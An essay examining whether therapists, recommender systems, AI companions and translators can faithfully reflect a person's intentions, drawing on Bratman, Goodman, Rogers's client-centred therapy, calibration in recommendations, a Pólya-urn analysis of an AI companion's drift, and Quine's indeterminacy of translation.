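# Can a system that models its users reflect their intentions faithfully?

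## What it would mean to reflect a person faithfully

A user model is whatever a listener or system holds about a person and uses to predict, interpret or serve that person. A therapist forms one of each client, and a translator one of each speaker. A film service stores one as rows of numbers, and an AI chat assistant may store one as notes from earlier conversations. In the ordinary sense, such a model is faithful if it reflects what the person means and wants without adding to it or distorting it. The partial-frame argument is that no model can do this, because every listener or system has to choose what to keep, and to do so by some standard.

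Reflecting a person faithfully is difficult because the same remark can support several defensible summaries. For example, a woman tells a friend, "I meant to ring my sister on Sunday, but once the children were asleep I just sat in the garden, and it was lovely." The friend could sum this up as "You're worn out", "You had a nice evening" or "You still want to ring your sister". The first goes beyond her words, since she never mentioned being tired, but the friend may know that she has slept badly for weeks. The second stays close to her words but leaves out her sister. The third assumes she still plans to call, which she might confirm or deny. The choice matters once the friend acts on it, for example by offering to babysit or reminding her about the call.

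### Desires, intentions, preferences and values

Part of the trouble is that "what she wants" covers several states of mind. A desire is a pull towards something, and it may pass. An intention is a goal that the person has settled on and is disposed to act on. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) explains the difference through planning. People settle on plans in advance to coordinate what they do at different times and with one another. Intentions are parts of these plans, so they have to fit together. Someone can sensibly want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend both. People also sometimes settle on one of several options that attract them equally. In those cases, an observer who knew all their desires and the strength of each still couldn't tell what they intend.

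Bratman identified commitment as the distinguishing feature of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that even a person's strongest desire may not be an intention, because it need not commit the person to act. Someone who intends to do something tends to stick to it without reconsidering, and begins to reason about how to do it. The plan is usually partial, and the person fills it in as the time approaches. If the woman still intends to ring her sister, she will look for a free evening and avoid promising it to anyone else, but she may not have picked the day. In that case, a friend who says "You're going to ring her on Tuesday" has added a detail she hasn't decided. Other people have not settled on anything yet, so they have no intention for a listener to reflect.

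Actions are an uncertain guide to intentions, as one of Bratman's examples shows. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. Trying for both still makes sense, because each is hard to hit and two attempts raise the chance of hitting one. If the player hits target 1 through skill, they seem to have hit it intentionally. But if they intended to hit target 1, then by symmetry they also intended to hit target 2, and those two intentions cannot both succeed. Bratman concludes that the player intended only to try for each. The philosopher Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies states that resemble intentions, and others would keep both intentions and relax the demand that they be consistent. If Bratman is right, an observer who assumes that people intended whatever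 they did purposefully will attribute to them plans they do not have.

A preference is a ranking of options, which a person may state or an observer may infer from choices. Judging by what she did on Sunday evening, the woman prefers the garden to the telephone, but she might rank them the other way if the friend asked her. A value is something she thinks is worth caring about and uses to judge her own desires and choices, such as being a good sister. A person's values and intentions can conflict, as in the encyclopedia's example of a smoker who concludes that he ought to quit but decides to carry on smoking. An assistant that modelled only his intention would help him buy cigarettes, while one that modelled only his value would urge him to stop. Both would reflect part of him faithfully, so anyone who claims that a model is faithful has to specify what it is faithful to.

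### The partial-frame argument

A frame is the set of categories, assumptions and purposes an observer uses to select and interpret what a person says or does.

1. Every response to a person selects. A listener cannot repeat everything, and even by staying silent the listener treats a moment as one that needed no reply.
2. Selecting needs a standard of relevance, by which one remark is worth repeating and another is not.
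3. The standard comes from the observer: from training, purposes and habits of thought.
4. So no reflection of a person is neutral.

People who use the argument often go further and conclude that every reflection distorts. A forum post, *AI that represents you can't be neutral*, uses everyday examples to support the weaker claim that observers bring something of their own. Two doctors see the same symptoms and reach different diagnoses, and two lawyers build different cases from the same facts. The post concludes that an AI system acting on someone's behalf needs that person's way of interpreting facts as well as the facts. The examples do support the weaker claim, but they don't show that all observers get things wrong, since one of the two doctors may have the right diagnosis.

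One source of the argument is *Languages of Art* (1968), by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman argued against the rule that a painter should make a faithful picture by copying the object just as it is. Kortbein explains the objection in *Nelson Goodman, "Reality Remade" (from Languages of Art)*. The man in front of the painter is also a bunch of atoms, a collection of cells, a fiddler and a friend. If he is all of these, no single one is the way he is, so the rule doesn't help the painter choose what to copy.

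Goodman, following the art historian Ernst Gombrich, argued that there is no innocent eye, so the rule cannot be saved by telling the painter to copy the man as a normal eye sees him, in good light and without prejudice or interpretation. In the passage that *Innocent Eyes* reproduces, the eye "selects, rejects, organizes, discriminates, associates, classifies, analyzes, constructs", and nobody can afterwards separate what it received from what it made of it. The lecture notes *Theories of Pictorial Representation* add that a sober portrait interprets the sitter as much as a savage caricature does, but in a different way. A photograph is also an interpretation, because the photographer chooses the instrument and how to handle it. The same applies to listeners. The woman in the garden is at once a tired parent, a contented one and a sister with a call to make, and "Reflect her as she is" does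 not tell her friend which of these to mention.

*Relativism* (2021), a lecture handout on Goodman's essay *The Way the World Is* (1960), reports that he considered and rejected the view that descriptions distort. If there were one way the world is, every description might fall short of it, but Goodman denied that there is one and held that many descriptions can be correct, each by its own standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that he still set strict constraints on what counts as a true description, including simplicity and coherence with what people already have good reason to believe.

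Some critics think that Goodman still left too much to the observer. Hilary Putnam allowed that people may in a sense have made the Big Dipper, by picking out some stars and naming the group, but not that they made the stars. Convention partly sets the boundaries of the word "star", but it doesn't determine whether the word applies to anything. Putnam's point seems right for user models too. A listener has some freedom over where "exhaustion" ends and "boredom" begins. But once the listener has drawn the line, the number of a person's remarks that fall on each side is a matter of fact, which the listener can get wrong.

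### Omission without distortion

The partial-frame argument supports the conclusion that every reflection depends on some standard. It doesn't follow that every reflection distorts, because leaving something out doesn't always misrepresent what remains. A distortion is a systematic difference between the model and the person on a matter for which someone uses the model. Goodman's example of a tailor's swatch shows how an omission can fall short of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) describes the swatch as a sample of the cloth's colour and texture but not of its size or shape. A customer choosing a colour is not misled by the swatch's small size. A customer who took it as a guide to the length of the roll would be misled, but tailors and their customers share a practice that rules out this reading.

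A listener can leave out most of what a person says without distorting it. Suppose that over some months a person makes 100 remarks, 70 about exhaustion and 30 about small pleasures, and that a listener can repeat only ten. Repeating seven about exhaustion and three about pleasures omits 90 remarks but keeps the proportion. Repeating ten about exhaustion omits just as many, but anyone who relied on those ten to judge the balance of the person's life would conclude that it held no pleasures.

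The listener could also pick the ten by lottery, which is a possible counterexample to the claim that selecting needs a standard of relevance. A lottery requires no judgement about which remarks matter, and it gives seven and three on average, though a single draw gives exactly that split only about 28 percent of the time, and ten and none about 2 percent. But the listener has still decided to count remarks and to count them all equally, which is a standard of some kind, even though it does not favour exhaustion over pleasure.

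The standard can also come from the person being reflected. The woman can say to her friend, "Just tell me what I've said about my sister." The friend must still interpret the request through their own frame, but the woman has set the standard and can correct it.

Keeping the seven-to-three proportion is itself a choice of standard, however, so it is not simply the right answer. The figures come from research on recommender systems, which suggest films or songs. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated recommendations*, argued that someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films can reasonably expect a list that is about 70 percent romance. Matching the proportions in this way is called calibration. Steck also pointed out that a system that aims only at accurate prediction may not produce a calibrated list. If each romance has a 0.7 chance of suiting the viewer and each action film a 0.3 chance,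 a list of ten romances contains seven suitable films on average, while a list of seven romances and three action films contains 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8. The most accurate list therefore contains only romances.

*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) shows that the best list depends on what the viewer will do with it. Suppose the viewer is in the mood for romance with probability 0.7 and for action with probability 0.3, and a film of the wrong genre is worth nothing. Films of the right genre vary in value, following an exponential distribution with an average of 1. If the viewer has time for only one film, only the best film on the list matters, and the best of *k* films in the right genre is worth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* on average. Ten romances are then worth 0.7 × 2.929, or about 2.05. Seven romances and three action films are worth 0.7 × 2.593 + 0.3 × 1.833,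 or about 2.365, and no other split of ten does better. The proportional list is best here because the viewer wants one good film and the system doesn't know which genre they will be in the mood for.

Other standards are available. Kaya and Bridge (2019) compared calibration with methods that also consider how relevant each film is to an interest, so that a genre's share of the list can differ from its share of the viewer's past. A survey, *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), notes that past preferences may not all matter equally and that old ones may no longer hold. The same doubts apply to remarks about exhaustion. If all 30 remarks about pleasures came in the last month, a list with seven items about exhaustion and three about pleasures matches the totals but hides a recovery. If one of the 70 remarks about exhaustion was about falling asleep at the wheel, it may deserve more room than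 the other 99 remarks together.

### Four problems and two tests

People who call a reflection unfaithful may mean that it omits something or that it distorts something, and the remedies differ. Omission is often harmless, and when it isn't, allowing more room or choosing better what to keep will help. Distortion requires comparing the model with the person on the matter in question, for example by counting the remarks and finding that none mention what the person enjoys.

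Indeterminacy means that all possible evidence fits several conflicting models, and no further fact settles which is right. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought this was true of translation. Indeterminacy is easy to confuse with ignorance, but listening more can't resolve it. By contrast, someone who simply doesn't know whether a friend still means to call her sister can usually find out by asking.

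Influence is a change in the person caused by the model or by what someone does with it. If the friend says "You're worn out" every week, the woman may come to describe herself that way, and what began as a guess will have become accurate because the friend repeated it. Checking the model against her later remarks would not reveal this influence. That would require knowing how she would have talked without the friend's summaries.

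There are also two ways to test a model of a person. A predictive test measures how well it forecasts what the person will say or do, and an endorsement test checks whether the person, on reflection, accepts it as theirs. *AI that represents you can't be neutral* uses a predictive test. It splits an autobiography in half, gives a language model material from the first half and asks questions with answers in the second. One autobiography was by Yukichi Fukuzawa, a leading figure in Japan's modernisation. One question was how Fukuzawa would characterise someone who studied naval arts under the Dutch and later helped to prevent a military conflict. With only the text or facts drawn from it, the model took this person to be Captain Kimura, under whom Fukuzawa had served. When it was also given a short document describing Fukuzawa's habits of interpretation, it correctly chose the second-in-command,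 Katsu Rintaro.

The example is weak evidence that the document captured how Fukuzawa thought, since it depends on identifying one historical figure. A commenter also objected that people write autobiographies late in life and all at once, so the first half is already influenced by the second. The post's author also holds that only the person can verify such an interpretation, which amounts to the endorsement test. Fukuzawa could not take that test because he died in 1901.

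A model can pass the test of prediction and fail the test of endorsement, or the reverse. It might forecast every cigarette the smoker lights but describe him as content to smoke, a description he would reject. Another person might warmly accept a flattering portrait that predicts nothing they do. With the 100 remarks, a listener who always expects the next one to be about exhaustion will forecast better than one who guesses in proportion to how often each topic comes up, for the same reason that ten romances beat a mixed list. But the speaker may reject the resulting picture of a life without pleasures. Therapists, translators, recommenders and chat assistants hold different models of people, but one can compare these models by asking which of the four problems each has and whether anyone has tested it by prediction, by endorsement or by neither.

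## A therapist who repeats what the client says

In the 1940s the American psychologist Carl Rogers developed non-directive, or client-centred, therapy, in which the therapist gives no advice and mostly reflects back what the client has expressed. It is a good first test of the partial-frame argument because Rogers tried to return a person's meaning without steering it, which the argument rules out.

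In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) listed what the therapist has to give up: questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion and reassurance. The therapist shows understanding of the client's feelings, mainly by reflecting and clarifying them, and neither approves nor disapproves. If a client says, "I can't face going back to that office", a non-directive therapist might reply, "The thought of going back is too much for you", but would not ask whether the client had considered changing jobs. The client decides what to talk about, how often to come and when to stop.

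Rogers justified this restraint by arguing that clients have their own drive towards maturity, so the therapist only has to act as a catalyst. He also claimed that the results were predictable. Clients first pour out their feelings, then understand them, and finally choose new goals and act on them. Their new behaviour is more mature and fits better with other people's needs. After playing a recorded first interview to his students, Rogers realised that he had known in advance how the later interviews would go.

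That predictability could count against Rogers. Clients with very different troubles may all move in one direction because they share a drive, as he thought, or because their therapists are all encouraging the same things. Rogers cited an analysis by the psychologist Snyder, who found a similar sequence in a number of cases, but that finding fits both explanations.

The method also had a standard for what was relevant, since therapists were supposed to reflect feelings. Rogers quoted a young minister learning the method who listed reflecting content instead of feeling among a beginner's errors. A therapist listening to the woman who sat in her garden instead of ringing her sister would faithfully reflect how she felt about the evening, but might leave out that she still intended to call.

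Rogers came to dislike the word "reflect". In his 1975 essay *Empathic*, he recalled that a social worker had given him the idea of reflecting feelings and that it had improved his work at the time. He and his students then got recording equipment and studied therapists' replies one by one. Others began to describe the whole approach as a technique, and at worst as repeating the client's last words. This shocked Rogers so much that for some years he said almost nothing about empathic listening. He later described empathy as a way of being with another person, in which the therapist enters the client's private world and frequently checks their understanding of it. Lietaer's *La evolucion historica del paradigma de Carl Rogers* traces a similar change in the whole school, from a non-directive attitude to one centred on the client's experience.

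Rogers and his students could also pick out from the recordings the reply after which a client's talk became superficial, and the reply that turned dull talk into self-exploration. If single replies can do this, a therapist who values self-exploration can encourage it without meaning to, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a therapist who doesn't steer.

### Truax's analysis of one case

Charles Truax, a colleague of Rogers's in Wisconsin, looked for signs that Rogers did encourage some kinds of talk over others. He published the results in the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* in 1966 as *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy*. A reinforcer is a consequence that makes a behaviour more frequent. In earlier experiments, researchers had influenced what people talked about by murmuring "hm-hm" after certain remarks. According to *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus*,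 psychologists immediately used these experiments to argue that Rogers's therapy was directive too. A murmur may encourage one person but not another, and the same article criticises many of the experimenters for deciding in advance what would count as a reinforcer, without considering who was murmuring to whom.

Truax studied real therapy instead, using excerpts from recordings of a single long and successful case of Rogers's. He examined nine classes of client behaviour, such as expressing insight. For five of the nine, the quality of Rogers's response depended on how much of that behaviour the client had just shown. Four of those five became more frequent as the therapy went on.

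If the ratings were sound, one case without a control is enough to support the first finding, that Rogers did not respond in the same way to everything this client said. The second finding is harder to interpret. By Rogers's own account, clients in successful therapy gain insight as they go along, so insight could have become more frequent however he responded to it. Truax also chose a case that had gone well, which made improvement likely from the start. To show that the responses caused the change, a researcher would have to vary them. For example, a therapist could respond most warmly to one kind of remark for several sessions and to another kind for the next several, while the researcher checked whether the client made more of whichever kind was getting the warmer response.

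Philip Caracena, who studied how therapists respond when clients express dependency, distinguished elicitation from learning. A therapist who takes up a remark may simply elicit more on the same topic. If the client is learning from the therapist's responses, they should also become more likely to continue the topic as the interview progresses, or begin to raise it more often themselves. Learning would produce the rise that Truax found, but so would recovery.

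More recent work covers many more sessions but still lacks a control. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, used a language model to score transcripts of 1,573 sessions with 37 clients. After more empathic replies, clients disclosed more about themselves and expressed more sadness, anxiety, fear and depression, and slightly less enjoyment. The associations were small, with coefficients of 0.086 for disclosure, 0.118 for the negative emotions and −0.037 for enjoyment, where 0 would mean no association. The influence may also run the other way, with therapists becoming more empathic when they notice that a client is approaching something painful. The results are still a reason to doubt that empathic listening draws out all parts of a client's life equally.

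A therapist and client can influence each other. *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology* (2021) analysed a well-known session between Rogers and a client called Gloria and found, among other patterns, that when one speaker became more dominant, the other became more submissive.

### Repeating and rephrasing

A therapist might hope to avoid steering by keeping to the client's own words. Knol, Huiskes and colleagues (2020), in *Reformulating and Mirroring in Psychotherapy*, examined how often therapists do this. They distinguished mirroring, in which the therapist repeats a key part of what the client said, from reformulating, in which the therapist puts it in new words. They studied 200 excerpts, 25 from each of eight cases in a Belgian randomised trial comparing two treatments for depression. Four cases used cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches patients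 to identify and change unhelpful patterns of thinking, and four used psychodynamic therapy, which is more exploratory.

The cognitive behavioural therapists reformulated in 86 percent of their excerpts and mirrored in 11 percent. The psychodynamic therapists reformulated in 61 percent and mirrored in 34 percent. The remaining excerpts fitted neither category. Strikingly, the psychodynamic therapists still preferred their own words, even though their manual advises them to hold back from interpreting. But the percentages could be quite different with other pairs, because there were only eight cases and 25 excerpts from the same patient and therapist are not independent observations. None of the therapists was practising Rogers's method.

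The transcripts show how each kind of reply affects a remark. One patient said that her mother had never minded spiders and would just grab them. After ten seconds of silence, the therapist said, "Tough lady," which turned a story about spiders into a judgement of the mother's character. The patient chuckled, softened this to "a bit of a tough lady", and added that she was trying to understand her mother. Another patient, talking about herself as a child, spoke of the child's pain, its longing for its mother's attention and the pity she now felt for it. The therapist waited and then repeated the word "pity".

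The second reply used only the client's words, but the therapist still chose to repeat the pity rather than the pain and longing. Knol and colleagues describe mirroring as impartial, but also as a request for the client to say more about a particular thing, which limits how impartial it can be. Mirroring keeps therapists from replacing the client's words with something the client didn't mean. It doesn't keep them from repeating words selectively, so accurate quotations could still give a distorted picture.

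Repeating and rephrasing do not seem to help clients much on average. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) tested whether more reflection went with better talk within a session, better ratings after it or better outcomes at the end of therapy. They combined 214 results from 43 groups of clients, totaling 2,710 people. The overall correlation was at most 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Reflections that added a guess about deeper meaning did no better than simple ones. By contrast, earlier meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.28 between clients' outcomes and the therapist's empathy, meaning how well the therapist understood and responded overall.

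The studies measured how often therapists reflect, not how well, so the effects of good and bad reflections could cancel out. The researchers also counted any result reported only as "not significant" as zero, which pulls the average towards zero. A lack of benefit doesn't show that reflections are inaccurate, because a therapist could describe a client's despair perfectly without relieving it. But the gap between 0.02 and 0.28 suggests that a count of reflections doesn't capture whatever helps clients about being understood.

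### Letting the client correct the reflection

Rogers thought the important part was how the client responded to the therapist's words. In his example, a man in a group has been making vaguely negative remarks about his father. The facilitator suggests that he might be angry, and the man says he doesn't think so. The facilitator then tries "dissatisfied", and the man agrees doubtfully. When the facilitator tries "disappointed", the man agrees at once, and adds that his father is not a strong person and that he has felt this way since boyhood. Rogers's colleague Eugene Gendlin held that the man was checking each word against a flow of feeling within himself, which he could consult before he had a word for it.

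If Gendlin was right, the facilitator's frame does limited harm. The facilitator's first guess will come from their own experience and habits, but the man can reject it, so over several attempts the description depends more on him. They repeat this endorsement test sentence by sentence. Rogers also cited research in which clients' ratings of a therapist's empathy agreed fairly well with those of outside judges who listened to the recordings, while therapists' ratings of themselves agreed with neither. Therapists therefore need the client's answer, because they are poor judges of whether they have understood.

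Elliott and colleagues illustrate how correction works with the case of a client they call Paula. Paula had begun to stand up for herself and worried about going too far. Her therapist summed this up as looking for a healthy balance between taking control and imposing on others, and Paula confirmed it while the therapist was still speaking. In an earlier session, the therapist had guessed at the reason for her feelings of failure. Paula was silent, sighed, waited nearly nine seconds, said no, and then gave her own explanation. The researchers recommend that therapists treat hesitation and lukewarm agreement as signs that they have missed the client's meaning.

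Clients may accept a wrong description because agreeing is easier, or because they trust the therapist's judgment more than their own. The man's answers are some evidence that he did not do this, since he rejected the first word and supplied details that the facilitator had not suggested. If he had said "Yes, I suppose so" to all three words, his agreement would have been much weaker evidence that the third was right.

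A client can also correct only what the therapist says. The man could reject "angry" because he heard it. If the facilitator had never asked about the times he enjoyed his father's company, he would have had nothing to reject. If a therapist responds to every remark about exhaustion but not to remarks about small pleasures, the client may find each reply accurate for months. To object, the client would have to notice a pattern across many conversations.

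### A companion with no preferred outcome

In 2026 the designer of an AI companion proposed a way to deal with such patterns. The companion is for people who want to talk and be heard rather than get advice. It is meant to have no preferred emotional outcome for them, so it does not try to bring about growth, healing or an end to grief. The designer worries that most companion systems favour improvement, and that a bereaved person whose grief continues may feel they are falling behind.

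The designer concedes the partial-frame argument's point that no single reply is neutral. The underlying language model is not neutral either, because its training rewarded supportive answers, which tend to end on a hopeful note. Developers would have to counter this tendency, for example by rejecting replies that human raters would score highly. The designer also accepts that a system built for reflection assumes that examining one's life is worthwhile, which not everyone believes.

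What the designer defends is a narrower claim, that the companion has no preference that accumulates over time. The comparison is with a random walk. Someone who tosses a coin before each step and goes left or right accordingly always moves in some direction, but has no overall tendency to go either way. Several rules are meant to keep the companion like this:

- It waits for at least three entries before forming an interpretation of the person, and updates its interpretations only once a month.
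- It stores these interpretations without speaking them, because people adapt to suggestions about who they are.
- It never drops a memory merely because time has passed, since silence about a painful event doesn't show that the person has got over it.

The designer openly makes one exception. When a person's distress passes a set threshold, the companion asks directly whether they are thinking of hurting themselves and tells them that human support exists and that it cannot give them what they need. The designer accepts that this is a preference about how the person's life goes and does not try to reconcile it with the rest of the design. The exception is easy to defend, but it turns a fixed property of the system into a policy. The designer has no general rule for when such a preference is allowed, beyond cases where the alternative is death, and worries that a later owner could use similar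 arguments to add more exceptions.

### Testing the defence with an urn

The designer also raises what would be the most damaging objection, that what a person says next depends partly on the reply they just heard, whereas a coin toss is unaffected by earlier steps. A simple model shows how much difference this can make.

Suppose a person has made one remark about exhaustion and one about a small pleasure. The companion picks one at random and reflects it, and the person responds with another remark of the same kind. The companion then picks at random from all three remarks, and so on. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. It works like drawing a ball at random from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

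On average, each step pushes the person neither toward talking about exhaustion nor away from it. If *a* of the *n* remarks so far are about exhaustion, the companion reflects one of these with probability *a*/*n*. The expected share after the next remark is therefore (*a* + *a*/*n*)/(*n* + 1), which equals *a*/*n*, the share before it.

Individual people still end up far apart. After two replies, the chance that both were about exhaustion is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both were about pleasure is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Every split is equally likely for any number of replies *k*. A particular sequence with *j* replies about exhaustion has probability *j*!(*k* − *j*)!/(*k* + 1)!, and there are *k*!/(*j*!(*k* − *j*)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*k* + 1), whatever *j* is.

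In the long run, each person's share of remarks about exhaustion settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so one person in five ends up below 10 percent or above 90 percent. If a coin toss had decided each remark instead, about 97 percent of people would have a share between 40 and 60 percent after 100 remarks.

The designer's own check could miss this. Under the proposal, one sign of failure is that the companion favours the language of resolution over that of ambivalence across a whole body of conversations. Someone who ran a similar check on the urn would find that about half of all remarks, over thousands of users, concerned exhaustion, and would conclude that the companion was unbiased. That would be true on average but badly wrong for many individual users. The companion's record of each person would also match what that person had said, and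 would predict their next remark as well as anything could.

The model makes strong assumptions. There are only two kinds of remark, the companion remembers all of them and gives them equal weight, and each reflection always prompts another remark of the same kind. Nothing in the person's life affects what they say. The last two assumptions matter most. Suppose instead a reflection prompts a remark of the same kind only some of the time, and otherwise the person talks about their life, where exhaustion and pleasure come up equally often. The table gives the typical distance (the standard deviation) between a person's share and one half.

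| Remarks prompted by the reflection | After 100 remarks | After 10,000 remarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| Half | 10 points | 1.4 points |
| Nine in ten | 22 points | 15 points |
| All | 29 points | 29 points |

So the defence is fairly strong for someone who brings plenty of their own material to the conversation, but much weaker for someone who mostly follows the companion's lead, as an isolated person may be more likely to do. No one has measured where real users fall in this table.

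Waiting before reflecting would help. If the companion first listened to 50 remarks of each kind, the typical long-run distance would fall from 29 points to 5, even if every later remark followed its lead. The proposed wait of three entries is much shorter, and it applies to forming interpretations rather than choosing what to reflect.

The companion could also reflect exhaustion and pleasure equally often, regardless of what the person has said. This would keep the share near one half, but it would give the companion a target for the conversation, which the design is supposed to avoid. It would also misrepresent someone whose life is mostly exhausting.

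Another remedy is to let the person correct the pattern as well as the single reply. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reflective Agency* that AI journaling tools should show users how they interpret what users write, so that users keep authority over what it means. The companion's rule of never stating its interpretations protects people from suggestions about who they are, but also prevents them from answering as the man in Rogers's example did. If the companion told someone that nine of their last ten conversations had been about being tired, that might influence them too, but they could reply that they had also had a good month in the garden.

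## A translator with no dictionary

A therapist and a client share a language, so a client who hears "angry" can reply that "disappointed" is closer. The American philosopher W. V. Quine asked what an interpreter could learn about people without sharing any words with them. His conclusion that translation is indeterminate goes further than the partial-frame argument.

### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist trying to translate a language that no outsider has ever learned. The linguist has no interpreter and can observe only what happens around the speakers and how they behave. Quine called this task radical translation.

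In Quine's example, a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". A linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess, but then has to ask questions, because people don't volunteer everything they would agree to. Suppose the language has one-word sentences meaning "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit may say only one of them, so listening alone won't reveal that speakers would accept "Animal" whenever they accept "Rabbit". Quine conceded that asking may influence the speaker's answer. A therapist takes the same risk by suggesting the word "angry".

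To ask questions, the linguist has to recognise the speakers' words for yes and no. If speakers answer with either "Evet" or "Yok", the linguist can repeat the speakers' remarks back to them, and whichever answer usually follows is probably "yes". The linguist can then try "Gavagai?" in many situations. Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the sensory stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it and those that would prompt dissent. If "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, the linguist has translated the sentence. The linguist might be wrong that they match, but only in the way that any generalisation from samples might be wrong. The linguist can identify "not" in a similar way, as an expression that turns short sentences speakers accept into ones they reject.

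The word "gavagai" is harder to translate than the sentence. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and anyone who points to one points to all of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* considers a remedy in which the linguist points to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" apparently can't mean a part. But the linguist must first have translated "is the same as", and the speaker's phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". In that case, the speaker would say yes even if "gavagai" did mean a part.

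To get further, the linguist needs what Quine called analytical hypotheses. The linguist cuts utterances into recurring pieces, treats these as words, and pairs them with English words and constructions so that the translations fit everything established so far. The resulting manual translates every possible sentence, including many that the linguist can't check against anything the speakers see or hear.

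Quine claimed that two linguists could write translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers say or would say, yet translate countless sentences incompatibly. He held that no fact would then make one manual right and the other wrong. Becoming bilingual wouldn't help a linguist choose between them, because another bilingual could speak both languages just as well and pair their sentences differently. Even within English, a perverse listener could attribute bizarre opinions to a neighbour by reinterpreting the neighbour's words, and nothing the neighbour said would refute the reinterpretation.

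Quine never produced two complete rival manuals, since that would have meant translating the whole language twice. He argued instead that the sentences a linguist can check directly are too few to determine the translation of the rest. His argument makes the claim plausible, particularly for abstract sentences such as "Neutrinos lack mass", but does not prove it.

### Three animals

A small example does prove something about single words. Suppose a farm has a rabbit called Flop, a hen called Peck and a goat called Bill, placed in a circle in that order, so that the rabbit comes after the goat. We can reinterpret the farmer's words by replacing each animal a word applies to with the next one in the circle.

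| Expression | Ordinary scheme | Shifted scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "Flop" | the rabbit | the hen |
| "Peck" | the hen | the goat |
| "Bill" | the goat | the rabbit |
| "is furry" | the rabbit and the goat | the hen and the rabbit |
| "lays eggs" | the hen | the goat |
| "chases" | the goat, then the hen | the rabbit, then the goat |

"Flop is furry" is true on the ordinary scheme, where "Flop" refers to the rabbit and "is furry" applies to it. It is also true on the shifted scheme, where "Flop" refers to the hen and "is furry" applies to it. "Flop lays eggs" is false on both, and "Bill chases Peck" is true on both.

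Let π be the shift, so that a name for *x* becomes a name for π(*x*), and a description of the things in a set *S* becomes a description of the things in π(*S*). Because π sends different animals to different animals, π(*x*) is in π(*S*) exactly when *x* is in *S*. All 15 simple sentences therefore keep their truth values, as does any longer sentence made from these words with "not", "and", "some" or "every". The same argument works for any rearrangement of the animals. Three animals can be arranged in six ways, including the original arrangement, so the ordinary scheme has five alternatives. With ten animals it would have 3,628,799.

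Under the shifted scheme, "lays eggs" means "comes next in the circle after an animal that lays eggs". If the hen stops laying, "Peck lays eggs" becomes false under both schemes.

The shift does no harm if an interpreter applies it consistently. If the farmer says "Flop is ill", a vet using the shifted scheme takes this to mean that the hen comes right after an ill animal. That is true only if the rabbit is ill, so the vet treats the rabbit. The vet would treat a healthy hen only if they mixed the schemes, taking "Flop" from one and "is ill" from the other.

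Quine also made the stronger claim that rival manuals could translate a true sentence as a false one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his separate argument for this. Two conflicting theories can agree about every possible observation, so a linguist who has translated all of a people's sentences about what they observe could still attribute either theory to them.

### Objections from Chomsky and Evans

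The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this is ordinary uncertainty. Evidence never singles out one theory in physics either, but nobody concludes that there is no fact about whether tables exist. Quine replied that translation has an additional problem. Once physicists adopt a theory, it settles what the facts are. But the whole truth about nature, as stated by that theory, would still fit more than one translation manual.

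Quine's reply works only if nothing bears on meaning except what speakers do or would do. Chomsky studied language as a system in the mind, and on that approach facts about how speakers process sentences could count against a manual even if it fits everything they say. Quine allowed that a bilingual's way of pairing sentences might have some neural basis, but he treated it as that person's private manual. Anyone who rejects his assumption that behaviour is all there is to go on can accept the whole story of the linguist and still think that one manual is right.

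The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in *Identity and Predication* (1975) that the way words combine narrows the possible translations. Suppose speakers refuse to call a brown rabbit with one white foot a "white gavagai". If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", they should accept the phrase, because the foot is a white rabbit part. A defender of that translation could say that "white" means "part of a white animal", but would then need another meaning for white stones. Evans thought that a theory of meaning should explain how people understand new combinations of words, and each such repair makes the explanation worse. Christopher Hookway replied on Quine's behalf that an interpreter can always make another repair, however odd the result. He may be right, but scientists routinely reject theories that need endless repairs, and linguists can do the same.

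Evans's objection is less effective against the example of the three animals, where a single rule reinterprets every word and combinations of words need no separate adjustment. Ruling out the shifted scheme requires something besides the truth of sentences, such as the fact that people learned the name "Flop" when the rabbit was present.

Other critics, including Simon Blackburn and John Searle, objected that Quine's thesis would leave people unsure what they themselves mean. This matters for the endorsement test because when the man in Rogers's group accepts "disappointed", he seems to know that it is right in a way that nobody else does. Quine would treat his answer as one more piece of behaviour for a translation manual to fit. Even on that view, his answer can eliminate "angry", which is all the facilitator needs.

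### Belief, meaning and an umbrella

Donald Davidson, Quine's student, took up a related problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). What people say depends on what they believe as well as on what their words mean. Suppose a hare runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". Either the word covers hares, or it means "rabbit" and the speaker has misidentified the animal. An interpreter who knew either the belief or the meaning could work out the other, but at first the interpreter knows neither. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe this as a circle, which Davidson proposed to break by holding one factor steady while studying the other.

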